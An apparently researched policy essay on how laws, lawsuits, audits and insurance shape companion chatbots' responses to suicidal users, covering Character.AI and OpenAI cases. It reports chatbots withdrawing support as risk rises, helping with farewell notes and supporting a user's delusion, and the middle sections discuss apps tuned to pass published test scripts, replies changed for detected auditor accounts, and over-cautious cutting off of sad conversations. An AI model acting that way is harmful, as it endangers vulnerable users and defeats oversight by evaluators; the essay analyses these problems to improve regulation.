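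Whether a referral is good care depends on what the chatbot says before and after it. A chatbot can ask whether the user is in immediate danger, suggest a service that operates where the user lives, and keep talking while the user decides whether to call. It can also paste a phone number and change the subject, which someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts for the first time may take as a sign that the topic is unwelcome. Chu and colleagues cite research in which replies that relied heavily on referral made people less motivated to seek help.

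Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes a more worrying form of this problem, in which the user loses support as the danger grows. Sentio warns that the study tested only one model and five of the 5,040 orders in which a user could reveal seven risk factors.

A company's legal incentives favour a brief referral. It satisfies a duty to refer, takes no clinical skill and lets the company show that it responded if the user later comes to harm. If the chatbot keeps talking with the user, it has more chances to produce a reply that is later used as evidence in court. California's annual count of referrals will treat a brief referral the same as one where the chatbot continues the conversation, so a chatbot that began to refer more people instead of talking with them would appear to be helping them more.

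MIRROR-Eval flags giving out a helpline number separately from assessing the danger and then directing the user to a specific service. Among the general chatbots, flags for the second response rose from about 2 per conversation at the ideation stage to almost 6 at the planning stage, while flags for simply giving out resources fell slightly. This suggests that the general chatbots were responding to the increased danger. The companion apps averaged less than 0.3 flags per conversation for the second response at either stage.

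### The closest thing to a before-and-after test

No published study seems to have tested the same companion apps before and after the laws took effect, or to have tested them from inside New York or California. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a baseline. One researcher posed as a teenager dealing with suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use in conversations with 25 chatbots, and the team analysed the conversations between March and July 2025. The 15 companion chatbots gave referrals in 5 of 45 conversations (11.1%), compared with 73.3% for the ten general assistants.

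Across MIRROR-Eval's two stages, companion apps gave referrals in 56 of 480 conversations, or 11.7%. This is close to the 2025 rate, but the match could easily be a coincidence, so it doesn't show that the laws achieved nothing. The 2025 rate comes from only 45 conversations, and the true rate could have been anywhere from about 5% to 23%. Brewster and colleagues also tested more apps, included problems other than suicide and held different conversations.

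General chatbots have had more repeated testing. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, reused 30 questions that clinicians had rated for risk in the team's earlier work. In March 2026, they put each question to five models 100 times through the consumer websites and 100 times through the *API*, the direct connection that software developers use. The models directly answered the riskiest questions 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% of the time through the API.

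Much of a consumer chatbot's protection may therefore come from filters and instructions that the company adds around the model. A start-up that builds a companion app on the same model doesn't get all of these automatically. The comparison isn't exact, since the website and the API may run different versions of a model. Cantor and colleagues also measured whether a model answered the question, not whether the user got good support.

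Any comparison over time also has to account for general improvement in AI models. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on an evaluation in which the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. Newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but most still helped with requests such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been obvious. If a companion app switched to a newer model in 2026, its replies might have improved even without a new law.

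### A test that could isolate the effect of a law

Researchers could adapt the difference-in-differences method from the NetzDG studies, using a comparison group that the law doesn't cover and measuring both what the law checks and what it doesn't. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Measure | Covered apps, before and after | Comparison group, before and after | Estimated effect of the law |
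|---|---|---|---|
| Referral after an explicit message | 10%, then 50% | 10%, then 20% | 30 points more |
| Harmful replies in long conversations without alarming phrases | 40%, then 30% | 40%, then 30% | None |

The law accounts for 30 points of the 40-point rise in referrals but none of the fall in harmful replies, which was the same in both groups. This pattern would support the weak version of the hypothesis, in which companies add the required item and change little else. If harmful replies in the covered apps had fallen only to 35%, the law would have slowed progress by 5 points, as the strong version predicts. If they had fallen to 20%, the law would have improved behaviour outside its requirements.

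Testers could compare the app's responses with those it gives in a state without a chatbot law. In each state, they would need an account with a local address and a local internet connection, because they can't know whether a company locates its users by address or by connection. This would reveal features that the company switches on only where the law requires them, but it would miss any change the company made nationwide.

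Researchers could detect a nationwide change by comparing covered apps with exempt products, such as research and technical assistants under New York's law. However, exempt products may improve at a different rate from companion apps, and the gap between Claude and Replika in MIRROR-Eval shows how different the two groups can be. Researchers would need several rounds of test results from before the law to check that both groups were already changing at a similar pace.

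When a company offers both an app and an API, testing both would help show what it changed. If replies improved only in the app, the company probably added a filter or new instructions. If they improved in both, it probably retrained the model.

If the referral rate rose from 11% to 25% in covered apps and stayed at 11% in the comparison group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 200 conversations in each of the four groups. At VERA-MH's price of about $1.10 per conversation, this would cost less than $900. The actual cost would be higher because most companion apps have no API, so researchers have to pay for accounts and automate a web browser, as Juneja and Lomidze did.

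The small number of companies is a harder problem. A thousand conversations with one app reveal a lot about that app but little about how companies in general respond to a law. If the company updated its model the same week the law took effect, researchers could not tell which one changed the app's responses. Testing ten or more apps every week for several months would make such coincidences easier to spot.

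The test would also have to start early. Before New York's law took effect, the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that some companies were already showing crisis messages when users wrote phrases suggesting suicidal thoughts. Companies may have added more of these messages while the bills were still under debate, so a baseline from the week before the start date could miss much of a law's effect.

Researchers can no longer record a baseline for New York or California. Those studying cookie banners could replay archived copies of old websites, but a companion app can't be replayed as it was in 2025 unless the company kept that version. Researchers could still record a baseline for the nine state laws that, according to Tobey and colleagues, take effect in 2027. Many large companies will already have added helpline notices because of the earlier laws, so testers should concentrate on new duties.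 Oregon's duty is a good candidate because it covers what a chatbot does when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Testers could send the same series of messages before and after the law takes effect, then ask clinicians who don't know the dates to judge the replies that follow the first helpline number.

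## Lawsuits over harm and the changes companies made

Families began suing chatbot companies over suicides before any companion-chatbot law took effect. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, blaming Character.AI's chatbots for his death. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in California. If having to pay for harm makes companies improve how their chatbots behave, both companies should have done so.

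A family suing over a death has to prove more than an attorney general seeking a fine for a missing protocol. But the family's lawyers can demand internal emails and test results, and the damages depend on the harm rather than on how many days the company lacked a protocol.

Lawsuits are slow, though, and a settlement leaves other companies unsure what the law requires. Character.AI settled *Garcia* in January 2026, almost two years after the boy's death, so no court decided which safeguards the company should have had.

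### Naming the missing precaution

A family suing for negligence usually tries to prove carelessness, which lawyers call *breach*, by naming a precaution that a careful company would have taken. A *design defect* claim concerns the product instead of the company's conduct. In many states, the family must describe a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect.

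A design-defect claim also requires the court to treat the chatbot as a product. The *Garcia* judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its chats. But Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. If a court calls it a service, the family has to rely on negligence.

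Lawsuits can favour visible safeguards because plaintiffs have to name a precaution the company should have taken. A lawyer can describe a parental alert in a sentence and point to a competitor that offers one. To argue that the company should have trained its model to notice indirect hints, the lawyer needs experts to show that such training was feasible and would have changed the conversation in question. The Raine family asked the court to order age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and independent audits. Other companies can read the complaint and see which missing features future plaintiffs may cite.

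But the same complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch its GPT-4o model a day before a Google release. Many later complaints against OpenAI make similar allegations, according to Ramakrishnan. A pop-up would not address these allegations, because they concern how thoroughly the company tested its model.

Visible safeguards can also help the defence. In its reply to the Raine complaint in November 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If a jury accepts this as evidence of care, referrals will protect a company even when the rest of the conversation was harmful. The jury could instead conclude that ChatGPT detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation anyway.

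This invented example shows how much depends on what families can prove. Suppose a chatbot would cause 100 units of harm a year. A helpline notice costs 1 and reduces the harm to 95. Retraining the model as well costs another 30 and reduces the harm to 35. Suppose also that every injured family sues and can prove that the chatbot caused the injury.

| Rule | Company's cost with notice only | Company's cost with notice and retraining | Cheaper choice |
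|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 96 | 66 | Retrain |
| Negligence, if courts require retraining | 96 | 31 | Retrain |
| Negligence, if courts accept the notice as reasonable care | 1 | 31 | Notice only |

If the company is unsure what a court will require, it retrains only if it thinks it has at least a 32% chance (30/95) of losing in court without retraining. Under strict liability, it retrains regardless, because it has to pay for the harm no matter how careful it was.

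Strict liability loses this advantage if few families sue. If only 40% do, retraining saves the company 24 (40% of 60) under strict liability, less than the 30 it costs. Under negligence, a company that expects courts to require retraining would save 38 (40% of 95), because meeting the standard removes all its liability. A clear and demanding standard of care can therefore work better than strict liability, but chatbot companies don't have one yet.

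### The case for strict liability, and an alternative

Ramakrishnan describes and disputes a different argument for strict liability, made by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil. Current science can't predict or prevent some of the harmful behaviour that emerges in AI systems. Weil argues that in those cases no court can name a precaution the developer should have taken, so negligence law lets the developer release a dangerous system without paying for the harm. Strict liability would make the developer weigh that harm before deciding whether to release the system.

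Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a system can itself be careless, because society has not accepted the release of AI systems with a significant risk of unpredictable harm. Society does accept the added risk to pedestrians when a truck driver takes a longer, prettier route, so courts wouldn't hold the driver liable just for taking it.

Weil's argument matters less for suicide and self-harm than for new kinds of danger. Tests have repeatedly shown that companion chatbots give harmful replies to suicidal users, so a developer can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee them. Families have a harder time proving what the company should have done about those replies.

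Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability can suppress useful features. A developer that pays for every misuse of a model's computer code will block some code that most people would use harmlessly. A company could similarly stop its chatbot from discussing suicide at all, because it would pay when a conversation went wrong and earn little when one helped. This is the over-removal problem again. Weil would respond by subsidising beneficial AI, but Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy wouldn't make any particular risky reply more attractive to the developer.

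Ramakrishnan proposes a middle course, the *behavioral malfunction doctrine*. If a chatbot clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to kill themselves, the jury could infer carelessness from the reply alone. The family wouldn't have to name a missing precaution, though it would still have to show the reply contributed to the injury. In a stronger version, the company would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

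Under strict liability and the malfunction doctrine, families don't need to prove carelessness, so they have less reason to uncover a company's safety failures. This could weaken deterrence, because in studies Ramakrishnan cites, the risk of bad publicity deterred companies more than damages did. Ramakrishnan still expects families to investigate, since evidence of worse conduct can bring larger damages, and thinks it unfair to make them bear the cost of informing the public.

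The malfunction doctrine would target behaviour better than a rule that depends on naming a precaution. But it would probably miss many failures, since most of those in DistressBench were omissions. A judge may hesitate to treat a cheerful answer to an indirect hint as a clear malfunction. The company could still defend itself by proving reasonable care, and its lawyers would probably start with the written protocol.

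### What the companies changed

This table sets the main court events beside the product changes that came at about the same time:

| Date | In court | Product change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Garcia* filed: negligence and design defect | Character.AI adds a helpline pop-up for certain phrases | Notice triggered by a filter |
| December 2024 | Texas parents sue Character.AI over harm to their children | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Model behaviour |
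| May 2025 | Judge lets most of *Garcia* proceed | None known | None |
| August to September 2025 | *Raine* filed: defective design and rushed testing | OpenAI launches parental controls and sends some distressed conversations to its reasoning models | Parental control; model behaviour |
| September to October 2025 | A Colorado family sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s | Exclusion of users |
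| October 2025 | *Raine* continues | OpenAI reports on retraining its model with clinicians' help | Model behaviour |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | OpenAI reports safer replies in long conversations (May 2026) | Model behaviour |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle *Garcia* and four related suits | Character.AI outlines more crisis resources and closer monitoring (2026) | Notice; monitoring |

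Google was a defendant because it had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* describes the 2026 measures and reports that Character.AI also let users block one another.

The lawsuits didn't reliably lead companies to change their models' behaviour first. Character.AI's earliest response was a pop-up, the same safeguard that New York's statute later encouraged. OpenAI did more to change its model, but it probably began that work before the Raine family sued. It published the results of its retraining only two months after the suit, and retraining on that scale probably takes longer.

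Other pressures coincided with the suits, and any of them could have prompted the changes. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, demanded information from both companies about their chatbots' effects on children. California's governor signed SB 243 the next month, and newspapers covered the deaths throughout.

Some of this pressure came from the lawsuits. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 wrongful-death suit. If those investigations led the company to restrict minors, the suit contributed to the change even though no court ordered it. Internal documents could show which threat managers were discussing when they approved each change, but a settlement usually keeps such documents private.

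Later test results also suggest that being sued isn't enough to make a company fix its AI's failures. Character.AI and OpenAI had both faced several suits over suicides, yet Character.AI's characters did far worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in MIRROR-Eval's mid-2026 tests. OpenAI had far more money to spend on its models, which may explain much of the difference.

### Keeping minors out

Unlike the other changes, excluding minors can reduce a company's liability without making the chatbot safer. It can still protect children, because a teenager who can't open a Character.AI chat won't receive a harmful reply there. The company also doesn't have to solve the difficult problem of how its characters should respond to a suicidal child.

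Excluding minors probably cost Character.AI little. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on 404 Media's account of court filings, puts the company's peak revenue at $5.3 million a month. Registered minors hold about a tenth of its 21 million US accounts. If those accounts brought in a tenth of peak revenue, they were worth about $6.4 million a year, and one settlement of that size each year would have cancelled out that revenue.

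The company may even have saved money by restricting them. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, nearly twice its best monthly revenue. Part of that may have gone to developing models, but many non-paying users must have cost more to serve than they brought in through advertising. This is another reason not to credit the lawsuits alone.

Teenagers bear most of the downsides of being excluded from Character.AI, and the company doesn't have to pay for harm to those who move to an app with weaker safeguards. Researchers would need to follow teenagers after they leave to learn whether excluding them made them safer overall.

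Excluding minors also does not protect adults. One suit against OpenAI concerns a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly supported his delusion that she was conspiring against him. Exclusion also works only if the company can tell who is a minor. The 40 attorneys general in the Illinois announcement called Character.AI's restrictions incomplete and warned that people could get around them.

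### Penalties for misleading safety claims

States can sue an AI company for misleading the public without showing that its chatbot injured anyone. In October 2026, eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI over its safety claims. One of them, Arizona's, accuses the company of deceiving Arizonans about the safety of ChatGPT (Arizona Attorney General, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*).

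A penalty for false claims gives companies a reason to make their claims match their products. Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot responds safely in 95% of crisis conversations, but the true figure is 80%. It can improve the chatbot, correct the figure or delete the claim. If improving the chatbot costs more than the claim brings in through extra sales, the company will correct or delete the claim, which stops misleading parents but leaves the chatbot just as dangerous.

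Deception suits are more useful when the law also requires companies to disclose safety information. California requires operators to publish their crisis protocols, and Colorado may require figures on how well safeguards work. A company that must publish its detection rate, and faces a large penalty for lying about it, can report a good rate only by improving the detector or choosing an easy test.

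Lawsuits used alone could make companies more secretive. OpenAI has published estimates of how often its models respond safely, and a cautious lawyer might now advise against publishing the next set. Ramakrishnan also worries that injury suits could increase secrecy.

### When the company can't pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owes more than $50 million and that Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and certain legal claims.

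Lawsuits contributed to Character.ai's bankruptcy but probably didn't cause it alone. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay and benefits from January to August 2026. That is about $9.5 million a month, so it would have lost more than $4 million a month even at its peak revenue and with no legal bills. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) likewise reports that the filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

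A company in this position is close to judgment-proof. A further $50 million in damages would mostly reduce what its other creditors receive, since the owners can't lose more than they have invested. Families who also sued Google had a defendant that could pay, but most start-ups don't have a partner that large.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives companies better incentives than strict liability when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. One of Ramakrishnan's examples has a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. The last two columns of this table work out the totals:

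| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's total cost under strict liability | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one because the developer can lose at most $5 billion. Under negligence, the developer adopts the advanced regime if courts require it, because $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million.

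Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but with these numbers that incentive is too weak. The comprehensive regime costs $200 million, while the basic one costs the developer $60 million even if it is always found liable. A start-up with $5 million in assets and $200 million in possible claims faces the same choices if every amount is divided by 1,000.

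Financial trouble may also have made Character.AI's chatbots worse. To save money, the company cut staff, switched to cheaper chips and began adapting freely available models instead of developing its own. These changes may help explain its poor results in mid-2026, though no one has tested the chatbots before and after them. A company that may not survive the year has little reason to spend money preventing lawsuits that would come later.

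### Safeguards under a new owner

Safeguards may also not survive a sale in bankruptcy. The 40 attorneys general pointed out in October that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that a draft contract for the platform contained none of the nine conditions the states had set for a buyer.

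In November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the opening bidder for the platform, at $10 million. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder was formed a day earlier and that the deal put no privacy limits on it. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made Character.AI name the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors.

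In the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), 42 attorneys general object to the plan and argue that any sale must leave out children's chats. They also say that the data includes risk scores for users whom Character.AI had flagged, and that the company told bidders about safety failures it hadn't disclosed to the court. Evidence like this could help a family prove that the company knew a user was in danger.

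Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. If Disney also pays in cash, the total of $44.7 million is less than Character.ai's debts, even before any new injury claims.

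The company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, a family whose child was harmed before the sale may have to seek payment from what remains of the old company. The buyer would still be responsible for harm its own chatbots cause later.

Character.AI's buyer won't receive the accounts of users under 18, which meets one of the states' main demands. This protects the children's privacy, but some of their chats may be evidence for lawsuits that families haven't filed yet, so someone needs to preserve them securely. Excluding these accounts also doesn't stop the buyer from admitting minors again. The buyer has said it will maintain Character.AI's safety standards, but state laws offer firmer protection because they apply to whoever runs the service. Even California's stricter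 rules for children let an operator admit them if it provides the required safeguards.

Whoever buys the software will get the pop-up and the word list, but may not get the people who know how to improve the model. Disney has said it will hire most of Character.AI's staff, according to Harrison Dupré, while the only employee the opening bid required Smirks and Pangs to hire was the company's top lawyer. The bankruptcy court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

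## Rules on procedure, rules on results, and outside testing

A family that sues a bankrupt chatbot company may win and still collect almost nothing. If a state requires a helpline notice, it can check for the notice before anyone is harmed, without a victim having to win in court. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm they cause, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run.

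### The case for checkable duties

Some harms never lead to a lawsuit. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) describes a precaution that costs a hundredth of the harm it would prevent. If the harm is smaller than the cost of suing, nobody sues, and the company has no reason to take the precaution. A chatbot that leaves thousands of users slightly more isolated could do a lot of harm in total without giving any of them a case worth bringing. Evidence can also disappear. Sarel notes that a chatbot may have learned the right answer by the time someone sues over the wrong one, so the claimant has to reconstruct how an earlier version behaved.

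Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more to run for every dollar that reaches a victim. With regulation, the state usually has to pay for inspections even when nobody would have been harmed, but checking for a helpline notice takes only a few minutes, so it costs little.

A company usually knows its own product best, which is a reason to rely on liability rather than prescribed procedures. That reason is weaker for a three-person start-up that doesn't know which crisis lines operate where. Such a company can more easily follow a statute that lists the required steps than work out what a court will expect under a duty of "reasonable care".

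Most of these advantages come from acting before harm occurs, which a state could also do by testing how the chatbot behaves. Notices are cheaper to check and easier to understand, but a rule could require more than notices. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using regulation and liability together is generally best. Neither is enough alone, because regulators know too little about the risk and companies too often escape paying for harm.

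### How a public test becomes a target

Suppose a state tests companion apps with 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user moves from loneliness to hints about suicide and then to a plan. (MIRROR-Eval could be a starting point, with new personas for American users.) An app fails a conversation if it misses the danger or gives a harmful reply. The company pays a $2 million fine if its app fails more than 10% of the conversations. This table shows four ways the company could respond. The numbers are invented, and the costs include lost customers:

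| Company's response | Yearly cost | Failure rate on published scripts | Failure rate on new conversations | Share of sad but harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a helpline notice | $10,000 | 40% | 40% | 1% |
| Train the model on the published scripts | $50,000 | 4% | 38% | 1% |
| End any gloomy conversation | $300,000 | 8% | 8% | 20% |
| Retrain the model broadly | $1,000,000 | 8% | 8% | 1% |

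If the law requires only a notice, the company adds one and makes no other changes. If the state publishes its test scripts and reuses them every year, the company trains the model on them and passes, even though the app still fails in 38% of real users' crisis conversations. Broad retraining would help far more people, but it costs 20 times as much as training on the scripts, and the company passes either way.

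Volkswagen did something similar with emissions tests. In 2015, US regulators found that the company had installed software in its cars that recognised an official test and ran the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

A chatbot company could get a misleading score without cheating. If its engineers use the published scripts to compare versions of a model and keep whichever version scores best, they will gradually fit the model to those scripts.

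### Unannounced tests by independent auditors

An auditor could instead test the system with conversations the company has never seen, using ordinary accounts and giving no warning. The type of account matters. In Germany, jugendschutz.net found that when social networks ignored a report from an ordinary user, they usually acted once the group reported the same post under its own name.

The company could pay for the audit through a fee, but the state should choose the auditor. A company that picks its own auditor has a reason to hire a lenient one, and the auditor has a reason to keep its client happy. In Burnat and Davidson's model, audits that the vendor couldn't block greatly increased its efforts to reduce harm, though that result comes from invented numbers.

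Companies could still try to identify auditors' accounts, for example from their internet connections or typing speed, and give those accounts safer replies. Auditors can make this harder by varying their accounts and behaviour. They could also compare test results with a sample of replies to real users, although this would require strict privacy rules. The law could treat deliberately detecting auditors as fraud.

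Hidden tests make it harder for a company to know whether it complies with the law. The state can reduce this problem by publishing the marking criteria, the pass mark and some examples, while keeping the test conversations secret. It could draw each company's conversations at random from a large pool and publish old ones as it replaces them. If every conversation changed each year, nobody could tell whether the apps had improved or the test had become easier, so the state should keep some secret conversations in use for several years.

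Random sampling also makes luck matter. With a 10% limit, an app that fails 8% of all possible conversations should pass, and one that fails 12% should not. The table shows how often the test would get each of them wrong:

| Conversations in the test | Chance that the 8% app fails | Chance that the 12% app passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 3% |

At VERA-MH's price of about $1.10 per conversation, the larger test costs only about $900 more, excluding accounts and staff. A larger test doesn't correct biased marking, though, so if a language model marks the conversations, clinicians should check a sample of its marks before the state fines anyone.

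Companies would still face some uncertainty, and they would respond to it. Shavell's 2008 survey describes research showing that errors in judging carelessness can lead companies to take too much care. For a companion app, that could mean interrupting many people who only want to talk about a bad day.

### Penalties for false alarms as well as misses

In the example, a hidden test alone doesn't lead the company to retrain its model, because ending every gloomy conversation has the same 8% failure rate as retraining and costs $700,000 less. To prevent this, the state could add harmless conversations to the test, such as ones with a user who is grieving for a parent or writing a sad story, and penalise the company when its app ends them.

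Suppose users have 100,000 such conversations a year. Ending gloomy conversations would interrupt 19,000 more of them than retraining would, so a penalty above about $37 per interruption would make retraining cheaper. The company could also avoid the penalty by showing a helpline number and letting the conversation continue, which legislators would probably want.

If the state penalizes false alarms too heavily, companies will ignore real danger. Missing a crisis can lead to a death, so the penalty for a miss should be much larger than for a false alarm. Direct evidence on how companies respond to penalties for both errors is scarce. The NetzDG can't serve as a test, because it set no fine for deleting lawful posts. The emergency-triage study of 15 chatbots is a better reason to try penalizing both errors, because nearly all the errors it found exaggerated the danger.

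### Penalties that grow with measured harm

A single pass mark treats an app that fails 12% of conversations the same as one that fails 40%. It also gives a company no reason to improve once its app passes comfortably. The state could instead estimate how many bad responses the app gives in a year and charge the company for each one.

Suppose users have 10,000 crisis conversations a year, and the company is charged $500 for each one its app handles badly. At a 40% failure rate, it pays $2 million. Retraining costs $1 million and lowers the charges to $400,000, saving $1.6 million. If the company could instead cut failures to 20% for $200,000, that would also be worthwhile, since it would save $1 million. Under the pass-mark rule, the company would still pay the full fine at 20%.

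The state would have difficulty counting crisis conversations because the company holds that information and pays less if it undercounts. The state could require access to the records or estimate the number from the company's total users, but that estimate would overcharge companies whose users are rarely in crisis.

The right charge is also uncertain, because nobody knows how often a bad response leads to an injury. Counting injuries wouldn't solve this. If one bad response in 1,000 caused a serious injury, the app would cause about four a year before retraining and about one afterwards, and numbers that small vary too much by chance to show reliably which companies have improved.

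### Reporting failures as well as referrals

Public reports can reveal poor safeguards even when no company is fined. Washington's chatbot law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to publish their self-harm protocols and the number of referrals they made. *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* (Subramanian, 2026) points out that the law doesn't require companies to publish their evaluation methods or failure rates. Subramanian wants them to release totals showing where their safeguards failed, without publishing private conversations, and to give qualified evaluators more detailed evidence.

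In the example, retraining cuts the failure rate from 40% to 8%, but a count of referrals might not show this improvement. The company would pay to find its own failures, but it could keep the reported rate low by barely looking or by defining "failure" narrowly. The state would have to set the definition and the number of conversations to check, and have an auditor repeat some of the checks.

Companies also need a reason to report failures honestly. If the charge for each reported failure is $500 and auditors find one in ten hidden failures, the penalty for hiding one has to be more than $5,000. The state could also waive the charge for failures that a company reports and fixes promptly. Checking a company's reports against its other published figures can help, as it did with Facebook's NetzDG report.

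### Mandatory insurance

Insurance could make a small company take account of harm it couldn't afford to pay for. Suppose the company in the example has $3 million in assets and faces a 10% chance each year of a $20 million claim. Retraining would cut that chance to 2%.

| Insurance | Expected yearly cost without retraining | Expected yearly cost after retraining | Saving from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
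| None | $300,000 | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Full cover, premium based on the app's actual risk | $2,000,000 | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Full cover, same premium for every app | Same premium | Same premium | $0 |

Retraining costs $1 million, so it pays only if the insurer can tell a safer app from a more dangerous one. If the insurer can't, a fully insured company has even less reason to improve its app than an uninsured one. Shavell calls this *moral hazard* and notes that insurers usually respond by covering only part of the loss.

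*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other ways insurers can reduce harm, such as monitoring customers, refusing to cover risky ones and paying for safety research. Some insurers have spread better safety practices, but others have underpriced policies to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information. An insurer that sets its price by checking whether a company has a crisis protocol would repeat the weakness of the state laws. It could do better by using a hidden test of how the company's AI behaves.

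Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the customer, and less with accidents that harm a product's users, because customers already avoid dangerous products. That reasoning is weaker for companion apps, whose users may be children or too attached to the chatbot to leave. Still, Trout's main proposal is to require a few large AI developers to carry catastrophe cover through a specialised insurer, which wouldn't help much with a small companion app. Trout also works for an AI insurance company, although the company did not fund the research.

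Insurance premiums based on risk could put some start-ups out of business. That may be the right result if those start-ups do more harm than their service is worth, but it would also favour large companies that can afford the premiums.

### Legal protection for companies that pass

A state could also protect companies from lawsuits if they pass an approved test. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable court decisions discourage companies from entering a market or developing new products. They find that meeting a safety standard should sometimes block liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

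Full protection seems too generous for a companion app. The retrained app in the example passes the test but still handles 800 of 10,000 crisis conversations badly. Those users could not recover any damages, and fear of lawsuits would no longer give the company a reason to improve the app further. A better reward might be protection only from punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. This could also make companies less afraid that, under rules like Connecticut's, their own tests will be used to prove they foresaw the harm.

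The company might pass with an expensive model and then switch to a cheaper one. Protection should therefore apply only to the version the auditor tested and end when the company changes it substantially. Legislators would also face pressure to approve an easy test, since companies will spend more to influence the test when passing it is worth more.

There is no evidence yet on how such protection affects chatbots. In the US employment cases, judges often deferred to employers' complaint procedures, and they might defer to companies' testing in the same way. A court should examine how the app performed, not just whether the company had it tested.

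### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. A developer could be liable for careless design, poor warnings or breaking a promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable for harm caused by an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if it had taken all possible care.

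The bill usefully connects procedural duties to lawsuits. If an AI system breaks an applicable safety law, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risk the law is meant to reduce. If the system complies, the court may take that into account, but the company can still lose. An app without a required helpline notice would automatically be defective, although a family would still have to prove that the defect caused the harm. If an app displayed the notice correctly but failed 38% of new crisis conversations, the notice would not guarantee the company a defence.

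A family bringing a careless-design claim usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design. Hidden tests could help by showing that similar apps respond safely much more often. The bill waives this requirement for a "manifestly unreasonable" design. It also allows a court to infer a defect from the incident itself if such incidents ordinarily result from a defect. This rule resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. The bill's definition of harm includes emotional distress, so a user could have a claim without a physical injury.

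When the developer is insolvent, the bill holds the company that deployed the system liable instead. This gives the deployer a reason to choose a developer that is careful and able to pay. The rule would not have helped much with Character.AI, which for years developed and deployed its own chatbots.

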